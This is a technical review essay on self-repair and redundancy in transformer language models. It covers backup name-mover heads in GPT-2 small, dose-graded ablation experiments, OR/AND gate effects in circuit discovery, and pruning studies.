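Dropout could discourage layers from cancelling each other's outputs. If one layer adds a vector to the residual stream and the next layer adds its negative, dropout with *p* at 0.1 zeroes about a tenth of the second layer's output at random, leaving those parts of the first vector in place. It also scales up the rest of the second layer's output, which then overshoots by 11%. A model that relied on precise cancelling would make noisier predictions during training.

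If dropout encourages backup heads and discourages cancelling, GPT-2 should have backup heads without the cancelling pattern, and researchers have found this. But two model families are not much evidence, and GPT-2 differs from newer models in many other ways. Phi-3 is a better comparison because it shares much of its design with Llama 2, although their training data also differed.

### Recovery from damaged inputs

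Models receive text with typos, missing words and transcription errors, though they don't lose layers in ordinary use. If these errors sometimes prevent one head from doing its task, a second head with the same ability would be useful, and training on ordinary text could produce it.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from damaged inputs. They trained two small transformers without MLP layers on arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers in new sequences with zeros or other wrong values. The training sequences contained no errors, but the larger model still got the next number right about half the time when 40% of the numbers were wrong. Five pretrained language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters also answered some questions correctly after Garg and Beck deleted, replaced or misspelled words in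 the prompts.

Garg and Beck tested whether particular heads were responsible for the recovery by disabling four, six or all eight heads in one layer of a small model, making them attend equally to all positions up to the current one. Averaged over layers, accuracy on the damaged sequences stayed close to normal. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. They regard it as a separate problem from self-repair after ablation, though a related one.

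This result is hard to interpret as evidence for or against backup heads. Heads in other layers may have compensated for the disabled ones, which would itself be self-repair. One layer could also matter a lot without changing the average much.

A simpler explanation for the recovery is that the sequences themselves are redundant. In 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, for example, the numbers on either side of the zero still show that each step adds 2. A model that reads many positions can find the pattern without any spare components. The small models were also trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1, which exposed them to internal disturbances even though they saw no damaged sequences.

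Transformers also tolerate errors in their own computation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduced errors at different depths in a 32-layer Phi model. Accuracy on a question-answering test was 81.3–82.2% with errors in one of the first 29 layers, and 80.2–80.4% with errors in one of the last three. The paper attributes this tolerance to the model's nonlinear functions and residual connections. Both are part of the architecture, so a model can be fairly robust even if training did not select for robustness.

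A more direct test of whether backup heads help with damaged text would use sentences in which a typo or odd formatting makes the name movers fail. If the backup heads then copied the right name, they would have a use in the intact model. This seems possible, because Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads copy names on ordinary text without ablation.

### Experiments that could separate these explanations

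GPT-2, Chinchilla and Phi differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of dropout. A better experiment would train the same model on the same data with no dropout, with standard dropout, and with whole heads dropped at random. Each version would need several runs, since the random starting weights can also affect which circuits a network learns.

Researchers could then remove the main heads for a task and measure how much the effect of each remaining head grows, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model would not be enough, because by that measure a known backup in GPT-2 small ranks above another head chosen at random only 60% of the time, which is little better than chance.

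If dropout produces backup heads, models trained without it should have fewer or weaker ones. Under the low-hanging fruit prior, backups should appear with or without dropout. Researchers could test this prior by training networks on two kinds of task, one with several solutions that can be learned separately and one with a single solution that has to be learned all at once. If the prior is right, only the first kind should produce much redundancy.

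Checkpoints from training would help to test natural dropout. If the hypothesis is right, they should show some heads losing an ability for a while and others acquiring it in the meantime. Testing iterative inference doesn't require training a new model. If researchers could isolate the signal that a name has been copied, they could add it to the residual stream while the name movers are disabled. The backup heads should then stay inactive.

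Some experiments have varied how much error a model is exposed to during training. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) studied a transformer that solves equations by running repeatedly on its own output. After training on "perfect" data, the model did not correct its own errors. It could pass on any value it had already computed, and the researchers suggest that weight decay may have discouraged further computation. They report that training on "imperfect" data can make the model correct itself.

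Garg and Beck got a similar result when they trained the larger of their small models further on sequences in which half the numbers were wrong. Its accuracy then fell to half when 90% of the numbers were wrong, instead of 40%. Its accuracy on undamaged sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Further training with 90% wrong numbers was less successful and reduced accuracy on undamaged sequences to 60%.

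In both cases, training with errors made the model more tolerant of them. This makes it more plausible that dropout, or failures that occur naturally during training, could lead to self-repair. But neither experiment measured backup heads, and the researchers added the errors deliberately in both. It is unclear whether ordinary training disrupts the model enough to have the same effect.

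## Whether compensating parts switch on or were already at work

In both the spare-parts view and the by-product view, later components change their output after an ablation, but the views differ on what those components were doing beforehand. In the spare-parts view, they are idle until another component fails, so a network in which nothing fails could do without them. In the by-product view, they always respond in proportion to their input, and the ablation changes only that input, not how they work.

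### Two toy functions

In the toy model by McGrath and colleagues, an input *u* sets the value of an early component, so *x* = *u* when nothing interferes. With *f* for the later component's response, the output is

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

For erasure, *f* = −*x*. For a true switch, *f* = 0 as long as *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise.

Measuring *f* before and after an ablation is enough to separate these two functions. It can't separate the switch from *f* = *u* − *x*, which fills whatever gap *x* leaves, because both are 0 when *x* is intact and *u* when *x* is missing. They differ only in between, where *u* − *x* grows gradually as *x* shrinks, and a single ablation doesn't measure *f* there.

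A researcher can distinguish the gap-filling function from the switch by removing only part of *x*. If *x* falls to half of *u*, the gap-filling function supplies the other half and *y* stays at *u*. The switch supplies all of *u*, so *y* overshoots to 1.5*u*. A more realistic switch might do nothing until *x* fell below some threshold, but its response would still jump or bend somewhere, unlike the gap-filling function's, which is a straight line.

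Comparing different prompts is no substitute for this. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was roughly proportional to how much the ablated layer had contributed on each prompt. That doesn't rule out a switch, because the switch in the toy model supplies *u* and so also compensates more on prompts where *u* is larger.

### A scale for partial ablations

Ahmad and colleagues ran a graded experiment of this kind in October 2026. They used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each prompt contained a factual statement and asked whether it was true or false. They made a false version of each true statement by replacing one attribute with another of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. The score for a prompt was the average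 logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one.

In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and *a*′ its activation on the partner prompt. The midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. A dose of λ sets the neuron's activation to

*m* − (λ/2) · Δ

This gives the scale described earlier, where +1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the partner's value. Doses below −1 exaggerate the partner's signal.

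Rearranging the formula shows that an ordinary ablation, which replaces the activation with a value *v*, is a dose of 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ. In a made-up example, a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes past a full swap, and +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the normal signal. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes up to 5.1 on pairs with a small contrast. Mixing such doses in one experiment could easily make a regular response look noisy.

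At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later part of the model by replacing its activation with its activation from the partner prompt, where the core received the mirror-image dose. They recorded how much of the score disappeared. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. This measure includes effects that pass through other components, so it can detect compensation in layers far from the output, where direct effects are hard to read.

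They propose that a part's contribution follows a straight line between the doses +1 and −1:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes from sources other than the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is negative, the part's contribution rises as the core's signal is weakened, and they call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the part passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay. The slope γ is the same for true and false statements, but each type has a separate intercept.

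### One neuron in Mistral

One example is a neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model that promotes the word "false" when active. For true statements, the fitted line has an intercept of −0.404 and a slope of −0.399. The table compares this line with the measured contributions, in logits.

| Dose | Contribution predicted by the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
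| −1 (full swap) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

In the undisturbed model, the neuron lowers the score for the right verdict by 0.77. It also lowers that score on false statements, by 0.75, because it pushes towards "false" less strongly there than on the true partner. At a dose of 0, where the core carries no information about the verdict, the line puts the neuron's effect on the score at −0.40. A researcher whose ablation produced a dose of 0 would therefore record about 0.4 logits of self-repair, even though the neuron would still be lowering the score for the right verdict.

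Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the neuron at +½ and −½. The line's predictions were off by at most about 2% of the neuron's range. If the neuron had been a switch with a threshold between +1 and −1, at least one of those measurements should have been well off the line.

The neuron helps substantially only at exaggerated doses, where the core pushes hard towards the wrong verdict, so a part that opposes the core supports the right one. By a dose of −7 the response has levelled off, and the line no longer predicts it. Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between +1 and −1, which span the activations a core neuron naturally has on the two statements of a pair.

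### Results across the four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 "directions" that come after the core. Of these, 54 were single neurons and the rest were other fixed vectors that attention heads or MLP layers write. Before running any doses, they used the weights alone to choose directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong".

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The lines' predictions for the half doses were typically off by at most 9% of the direction's range. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance in those measurements.

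The strength of the response varied widely, with the steepest slope at −1.16 in the Qwen model but only −0.03 in the Llama model. When the core was fully swapped, one neuron in layer 38 of the Gemma model went from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements, so it changed from opposing the right verdict to supporting it within the natural range. It restored 17% of what the swap had removed from the score on true statements and 25% on false ones. Most changes of sign needed a disturbance larger than a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues compared predicted and observed crossing points for 53 directions, and 32 of these crossed zero only beyond that dose.

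Two further results suggest that the slopes reflect how the models are built, not the experiment. First, the same main counterweights responded in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so they come from pretraining. Second, directions whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, this alignment predicted a direction's contribution in the undisturbed model about equally well, so it isn't specific to the slope.

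### The heads in GPT-2 small

The true/false task involves different models and components from the original discovery of backup heads. To check whether the law also applied in that original setting, Ahmad and colleagues returned to the two-name task in GPT-2 small. They treated the two name movers in layer 9 as the core and moved their outputs towards the values they take when the two names are swapped.

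The intervention could reach ten of the studied heads, all in layers 10 and 11. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backup name movers, the third name mover, and the negative head in layer 10 that performs copy suppression. The negative head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The steepest slope among the five backup heads was −0.13, and two had slopes of only about −0.02.

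The law did not fit the other three heads. Two were backup name movers whose slopes were indistinguishable from zero. This is a problem for the law as an explanation of backup heads, but it doesn't show that these two are switches, since they stayed flat even at exaggerated doses. They may not have responded because the experiment disturbed only two name movers and left the third able to respond, whereas Wang and colleagues had disabled all three.

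The third was the negative head in layer 11, whose contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the core affected it mostly through the negative head in layer 10, which was also changing. When they added the layer 10 head to the core, so that they controlled its output too, the layer 11 head's response became nearly linear and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. This convincingly explains the exception, but it also means that a part's slope depends on which other components the researchers leave free to change.

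The GPT-2 results are somewhat fragile. With the undisturbed run left out of the fit, two of the reachable heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a head that the intervention could not reach appeared to have a reliable one.

Two more heads that Wang and colleagues classed as backups are in layer 9, the same layer as two of the three name movers. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so these backups can't read those name movers' output, and the third name mover is a layer later. Disabling the name movers therefore can't change what the two backups output. The backups were already contributing and only became more important relative to the remaining heads.

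### What a straight line leaves open

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. Their evidence supports this well for the Mistral neuron and the copy suppression head, but less well as a general account of self-repair.

A part with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. Another Mistral neuron, in layer 24, has an intercept of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. By the fitted line, it contributes 0.002 at the normal dose, 0.095 at a dose of 0 and 0.188 after a full swap. It counts as a counterweight, but it behaves like the gap-filling function *f* = *u* − *x*, because its overall contribution is close to zero until the core's signal weakens, and then it helps.

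Such a neuron doesn't switch on, because it responds to the core at every dose. It could still be called a spare, because the model would do about equally well on this task without it. In the intact model, its response to the core and its information from other sources happen to cancel. The dose experiment is therefore mainly evidence about whether a part has a threshold, which is a separate question from whether the part contributes anything in the intact model.

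The test for a threshold also has limits. The half doses lie between doses already used to fit the line, so almost any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted them better than the fitted line, with about a quarter of the squared error, and a parabola did better still. The researchers acknowledge that the responses curve slightly and that the experiment doesn't single out a straight line. They note that adding a quadratic term barely changes the slopes, but this is weak support because the doses are symmetric around zero, so the term would have little effect on the slope even if the responses curved sharply.

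The experiment could also miss a spare that activates when the core's signal is absent and stays quiet when a clear signal is present, whether for "true" or "false". Its contribution would peak at a dose of 0 and be low at both +1 and −1. A line fitted to those three points would be flat, so the spare would be among the 13 directions without a reliable slope. Seven of the 13 had slopes close to zero. Ahmad and colleagues describe the role of all 13 as unresolved and say explicitly that their work does not rule out parts that activate only under ablation.

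The choice of directions also matters, because a part that promotes or suppresses words such as "true" is likely to affect a true/false verdict directly. Parts that aren't linked to recognizable words in this way might compensate differently, and the proportion of counterweights among them could be quite different. The main experiment also covers only one task and measures the answer at only one position. A judgement between two options can be placed on a scale between them, but open-ended text has no obvious equivalent.

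Despite these limits, this is the best evidence so far on how compensation develops as a signal weakens. Most of the parts tested responded gradually, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-repair usually depends on a mechanism that detects failure.

### What backup heads do on other text

The dose experiment doesn't show where the backup name movers get the right name once the name movers are gone. An argument in the appendix of the same paper helps narrow this down. If a researcher replaces the core's output with one fixed value, later parts receive the same input from the core on both prompts of a pair, so that input no longer indicates which answer is right. A part that still supports the right answer must get that information elsewhere, which is the "own" term in the equation.

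The obvious source for a backup head is the sentence itself, since the head can attend to "Mary" and copy the name as a name mover does. On this reading, the slope measures how strongly the name movers suppress the head, whose ability to copy names doesn't depend on them.

Two observations by Rushing and Nanda, described earlier, support this reading. Backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text, and this is the more direct evidence that they aren't idle spares, since it doesn't involve ablation. But a head that copied names very rarely would be close to idle in practice.

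The other observation is that backup heads began to copy the name when their input was replaced with the earlier version of the residual stream that the name movers read. The information the backup heads need is therefore available before the name movers act, and they can use it without special preparation by other components.

However, the transplant doesn't rule out a switch. The earlier version of the stream lacks the name movers' output, so a head that activated when that output was missing would respond in the same way. The earlier version also lacks everything else added by the layers in between, so the experiment can't identify what normally suppresses the backup heads.

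A more informative experiment would combine the two methods by starting from the transplanted stream and adding the name movers' output back in small steps. If a backup head acts as a switch, it should keep copying the name until that output reaches some level, then stop abruptly. If it responds in proportion, its contribution should decline steadily from the first step. The slopes Ahmad and colleagues found for five of the backup heads suggest a steady decline, but they measured them by moving the core from one name towards the other rather than by restoring a missing signal.

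## How much can be removed without loss

As researchers weaken GPT-2 small's name movers, the backup heads gradually become more important. Gong and colleagues scaled down the output of all three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much further the logit difference fell at each step when they also removed a backup head. The additional drop averaged 0.047 with the name movers at full strength, 0.062, 0.076 and 0.090 at the intermediate steps, and 0.104 with the name movers gone. These even increases suggest that the backup heads respond proportionally rather than switching on at a threshold, though an average over eight heads could hide abrupt changes in individual heads at different thresholds.

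A model could do without a part if removing it didn't worsen the model's performance on any text. Removing a backup head slightly worsens performance even when every name mover head works. Researchers can't reliably find unnecessary parts by ablating heads one at a time, because two heads may each compensate for the loss of the other.

### Why single ablations miss redundancy

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reproduce the problem in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, A and B. Each head adds 1 to a number *x* while it works and nothing after ablation. The output is

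*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

With both heads working, *x* is 2 and *y* is 1. With only one, *x* is 1 and *y* is still 1. With neither, *x* and *y* are both 0. This is an OR gate, since either head alone is enough to make *y* 1. Changing the output to max(0, *x* − 1) gives an AND gate, which needs both heads. In an ADDER gate, the output is *x*, and Chen and colleagues let B add 1.5 so that the two heads' contributions differ.

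| Heads left working | Output of OR gate | Output of AND gate | Output of ADDER gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR gate, ablating either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, but ablating both removes it. Someone who deleted every head with a score of zero would therefore delete both and break the model. The AND gate produces the opposite error. Ablating either head removes the whole output, so the two scores add up to twice the effect of ablating both.

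Testing heads in combination would solve this, but there are too many combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million sets of three, and nobody knows in advance how many heads can stand in for one another.

Running the test in reverse takes less compute. Researchers can start from a run on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name, and restore one part at a time to its normal value. This is equivalent to reading the table from the bottom. In the OR gate, restoring either head changes the output from 0 to 1, so this test detects both. In the AND gate, restoring one head leaves the output at 0, so the test misses them. Disabling therefore detects AND pairs, restoring detects OR pairs, and both methods detect ADDER pairs.

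Most automated searches for circuits only disable parts. If A and B can replace each other, such a search removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Chen and colleagues observed this effect of test order in GPT-2 small. They ran one standard search with different random seeds to find circuits of 1,000 connections on the two-name task. On average, two of the resulting circuits differed on about 90 more connections when the search only disabled parts than when it also restored them.

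They then used the two tests to sort the connections between components. A connection counts as OR if only the restoring test finds it, as AND if only the disabling test finds it, and as ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head. AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

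This is evidence that the earlier steps of the circuit contain redundancy, which measurements of direct effects on the answer would miss. The three name movers instead mostly combined as an ADDER at the output. ADDER gates also affected the model's predictions much more than the other two kinds of gate did.

These results don't establish how many connections are spare, because the counts vary with the search method. One method found roughly equal numbers of all three kinds, while two others found far fewer OR connections. The sorting also assumes that the disabling and restoring searches return lists of equal length. If the restoring list is too long, ADDER connections are misclassified as OR.

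### Removing the name movers and their backups together

Real heads seldom fit one gate exactly. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and the backups in GPT-2 small, separately and then together, on sentences where the logit difference was 2.57. The middle column adds up the drops in logit difference from ablating each head by itself.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single costs | Cost of ablating them together |
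|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If the two groups formed a perfect OR gate, the first two entries in the last column would be zero and the third would be 2.57. If their effects were additive, the third would be 0.58. The measured value is 1.30, and the extra 0.72 is the part of the logit difference that either group can supply when the other is missing.

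The second row is more surprising. Removing only the backup heads worsens the result by 0.30, slightly more than removing only the name movers, so the backups can't be removed without loss even on the task that gave them their name.

The third row also shows that half of the logit difference remains when all eleven heads are removed. The heads' direct contributions help explain why. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads together −0.77. Without the name movers, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads 0.39, gains of 1.11 and 1.16. About half of the heads' recovery therefore comes from outside the group that Wang and colleagues listed.

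Gong and colleagues also prove that no amount of care with single heads can solve the detection problem in general. Their example is a model in which

logits = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) · *b*] · *w*

Here *q* is 1 while the main heads work and 0 once they are gone, *b* is the backup's activity, and *w* is the change in the logits that favours the right answer. While *q* is 1, the term with *b* is zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient of the logits with respect to *b* is zero. The same would be true of a useless head with the same activity, so any score based only on a head's own activity, gradient and single ablation in the intact model must rate the two alike. They differ once *q* is 0, when the backup supplies all of *w* and the useless head supplies none of it.

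Without ablating any heads, Gong and colleagues ranked them by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers from prompt to prompt. This ranking placed a random backup above a random other head 93% of the time, almost matching their method of ablating heads with and without the name movers. But two heads can be active on the same prompts without being able to replace each other, so a high rank only makes a head a candidate backup.

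Their own method is less reliable for heads other than the name movers. They tested it on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small by comparing its ranking with how much each head contributed to the repair. The rank correlation averaged only 0.12, ranging from about 0.2 for the name movers to close to zero for the duplicate token heads. Backups are evidently much easier to find in a well-studied circuit than in an unfamiliar one.

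### Two stone-throwers and one bottle

Philosophers who study causation met the same problem long before anyone ablated an attention head. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. If we define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened, we reach the absurd conclusion that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break.

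The restoring test also fails to identify the actual cause here. If we start from a scene in which nobody throws, adding either throw breaks the bottle, so Billy gets as much credit as Suzy even though his rock hit nothing. Restoring can show that two causes are interchangeable without identifying which one produced the effect.

One solution is to hold part of what actually happened fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we keep that fact and ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw. The bottle would have survived, so her throw counts as the cause again.

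Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this solution to language models. They replace the outputs of some heads with the outputs those heads give on a partner prompt, in which a third name replaces the second "John". They also pin some later components at their values from the original run so that these can't compensate. Since nobody knows beforehand which components to pin, they average over many random choices.

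With pinning, the primary name movers in GPT-2 small scored 1.16 and the backup name movers 0.60, the same order as the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured. Without pinning, the order reversed, with the primaries at 0.14 and the backups at 0.74. The primaries scored lower without pinning because the backups could make up for their loss.

The pinned score holds the rest of the model fixed and measures how much a head contributes in the intact model. The unpinned score measures how much worse the model performs without the head when the other components can compensate, as they can in normal use. A head can therefore be important in the intact model and still be dispensable. To find out how much of a network is unnecessary, researchers need to let the rest of the model respond and remove all the candidate components together.

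### Searching over sets of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a search to propose promising combinations of heads, so they don't have to test every one. Each head has an adjustable score. At every step, the search adds random noise to the scores, picks the *k* heads with the highest totals, replaces their outputs with those from the partner prompt, and measures how far the logit difference falls. It then adjusts the scores to pick damaging sets more often.

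The number *k* starts large and shrinks during the search. In GPT-2 small it went from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1, and in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, from 142 down to 7. A large set is likely to contain both a main head and its backup, so the damage from losing both shows up early. The smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that just happened to be in the same set.

They tested the search on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B with five tasks: the two-name sentences, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a list of random words, and tracking which object is in which box. They removed the top-ranked heads and compared the damage with that from replacing every head's output. A score of 1 means the damage was equal. They also subtracted the average harm to the model's other tasks, because removing heads that every task needs would do damage without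 identifying the heads specific to one task. Each figure below is an average over the fifteen combinations of model and task, with more weight given to small sets of heads.

| How the heads were ranked | Damage to the task | Damage minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned search, settings tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Learned search, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Ablating heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 |

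With one setting per model, the search is hardly better than single ablations. The tuned settings do better on the second measure, but the researchers chose them using the same scores that the table reports, so the table overstates how well they work. The clearest benefit is speed on large models, because the search's running time doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task, the search took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for ablating every head separately. On the two smaller models, the search was slower than separate ablations.

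These results are some evidence against widespread perfect redundancy. If most important heads had complete backups, single ablations would give them scores near zero, and a ranking based on those scores should fail badly. But the ranking came within a few hundredths of a method designed to detect heads and their backups. The results are compatible with partial backups, since a head that loses half of its apparent effect can stay near the top of a ranking.

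Pinning put the name movers in the right order, but it mostly didn't help the search. Pinning every eligible component lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the chosen heads more specific to their task but reduced the damage from removing them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that testing heads in sets already exposes many of the same interactions, so pinning may add little. They also suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they have not investigated this.

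### Spare units in wider networks

These experiments all measure redundancy on one task at a time. Earlier researchers studied how much of a whole image classifier is unnecessary for everything it does. By 2021, several groups had shown that deleting a trained network's small weights could often shrink it by a factor of ten or more. That year, in *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues studied whole units instead of weights, and what happens to those units as networks get wider.

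A unit can be unnecessary in two ways. It is prunable if researchers can delete it without much change in the network's output. It is redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. Deleting a redundant unit may do harm, but adjusting the outgoing weights of those other units can compensate exactly.

Casper and colleagues trained the same networks at widths from a quarter to four times the normal size. The wider networks were at least as accurate. In the networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each doubling of the width multiplied the paper's measure of prunability by 3.2 to 3.9, so the number of prunable units grew faster than the networks did. Redundancy grew roughly in proportion to width, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 per doubling.

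The initial weights influenced what kind of units wider networks developed. For the same task, Casper and colleagues trained two sets of image classifiers that differed only in the spread of their random initial weights. With a narrow spread, wider networks were more resistant to random deletions. With a broad spread, they gained much less resistance, but their units were more strongly correlated with one another.

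Ablation can make redundant units seem essential, the opposite of the error it makes with an OR gate. Suppose two units always have the same activity, *u*, and the next layer needs 2*u*. The network might give one unit an outgoing weight of 51 and the other a weight of −49, for a combined input of 2*u*. Deleting the first unit leaves −49*u* and deleting the second leaves 51*u*, so both look vital, even though a single unit with a weight of 2 could replace them. These numbers are made up, but Casper and colleagues prove the general case.

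If deleting a part of a network does no harm, that part is unnecessary on the inputs tested. Removal experiments can still underestimate how much of the network is superfluous, because a smaller network with different weights might perform as well as the original even when deleting a part of the original does harm.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models. The networks were image classifiers without attention heads, and they distinguished far fewer things than a language model has to predict. A language model can nearly always use spare capacity to predict some rare word a little better, so it probably leaves less capacity unused than a classifier, which may have no use for extra units once it has learned its categories.

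### Forcing most weights to zero

Another way to find out whether a transformer contains more than it needs is to train one with most of its weights forced to zero. Gao and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), then compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned both models to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

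Ablating only the components in a sparse model's circuits, while leaving the rest of the network intact, severely reduced performance on the tasks. This tests for backups that pruning could miss, because pruning to the smallest working circuit keeps only one side of an OR gate. Good backups would have remained outside the circuit and carried on with the task, so the sparse models don't seem to have had any.

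The result suggests that ordinary training leaves task circuits much larger than they need to be for the same quality of prediction. It doesn't imply that a dense model is 16 times larger than necessary, because two models with the same loss can differ in total size, and a small circuit for each task doesn't guarantee a small network. A dense model may also use the same weights for many purposes. Its circuit for closing a quotation mark, for example, could include connections that exist mainly for other tasks. These connections would be entangled with the task but not redundant. Gao and colleagues describe the sparse circuits as more disentangled and easier to localise.

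Sparsity may also make a model less capable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up that tries to explain sparse models one weight at a time, describes them as retaining "some language modeling capability". If an ordinary model predicts text better than a sparse one of the same overall size, its larger circuits may be part of the reason.

### The decisive measurement

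To establish whether the backup heads in GPT-2 small are spare, researchers would have to remove only the backups, all at once, and measure the model's loss over a large sample of its training text. The name movers would have to stay in place, because otherwise the experiment would measure how the model responds to damage. Removing the backups one at a time would not be enough, since they may compensate for one another. Testing only on sentences about Mary and John would not show what these heads contribute to predicting the rest of the training text.

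Testing whether backup heads can be removed without loss would require a large sample, because most heads contribute noticeably on only a few tokens. If the backups lowered the loss by 0.5 on one token in a thousand and did nothing elsewhere, removing them would raise the average loss by only 0.0005, which a small sample could easily miss. Gradient descent could still preserve the heads, because even a rare benefit lowers the training loss.

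The result also depends on what replaces the backups' outputs. Zero ablation could make the backups look more useful than they are, and mean ablation over ordinary text would avoid most of this problem. If the loss still rose under mean ablation, the backups would be useful in the intact model. If the loss did not change measurably, they would be redundant on the training distribution, or close enough that it would be hard to explain why training kept them.

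Gong and colleagues come close to this measurement with two results. When they removed only the backups, the logit difference fell by 0.30, but they measured that on the two-name task. They also tested the model on unrelated text, but there they removed the backups and the name movers together. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged 0.09 between the model's predictions before and after the removal.

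If the intact model had generated the unrelated text, a divergence of 0.09 would mean that the loss rose by 0.09, with the typical token given about 9% less probability. That would be a substantial increase from removing eleven of 144 heads. On text that people wrote, the loss could rise by more or less than this, because a change in the predictions can also be an improvement. The figure also includes the effect of removing the name movers and comes from setting outputs to zero.

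When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers with eight random heads instead of the eight backups, the divergence was higher, at 0.24. The difference may partly reflect where the heads are. All eight backups are in the last three layers, while the random heads come from every layer, and removing an early head disturbs everything after it. Using random heads from the same layers would be a fairer test of whether the backups matter less to ordinary text than most heads do.

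The missing experiment should take little compute, because GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and Gong and colleagues report that their main search for backups on it runs in minutes without a GPU.

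## Whether redundancy counts against a preference for small circuits

Suppose that researchers removed all of GPT-2 small's backup heads and the loss on its training text did not change. The backups would then be spare, and a short argument against minimal circuits would follow:

1. The smallest circuit for a job has no removable part, because removing one would leave a smaller circuit that does the same job.
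2. A trained transformer has removable parts.
3. A trained transformer is therefore not the smallest circuit for its job.

The argument is valid, and it needs only one removable part. If two heads form an OR gate, removing both would break the circuit, but removing either one would leave a smaller circuit that still works. However, a circuit with no removable part can still be much larger than necessary, as in the earlier example of two identical units with outgoing weights of 51 and −49. Finding no spare heads in a transformer would therefore not show that the transformer is minimal.

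### Removable on what text, and how exactly

The first step is true by definition, but only if "the same job" means the same thing in both steps. The minimal-circuit claim concerns circuits that fit the training data, so the job has to be predicting all of the training text. Most evidence of removable parts comes from narrower tests. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which many heads could be removed, singly or in large groups, "without substantial loss in accuracy", but that work measured accuracy on particular tasks. Whether a part is redundant depends on the job. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that the pattern of redundancy in Llama and Qwen models changes substantially with the objective used to identify it.

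The job also requires a tolerance for changes in the output. A trained head's output is almost never exactly zero, so if the overall output had to stay identical, no part could be removed and the second step would fail for a trivial reason. With a tolerance, much can be removed. *SVD-Attention* (2026) looked for redundancy in the weights that determine where heads attend. In the layers it flagged in one question-answering model, removing more than half of the average head's "rank budget", the number of independent directions available to it, lowered the F1 accuracy score by 0.16.

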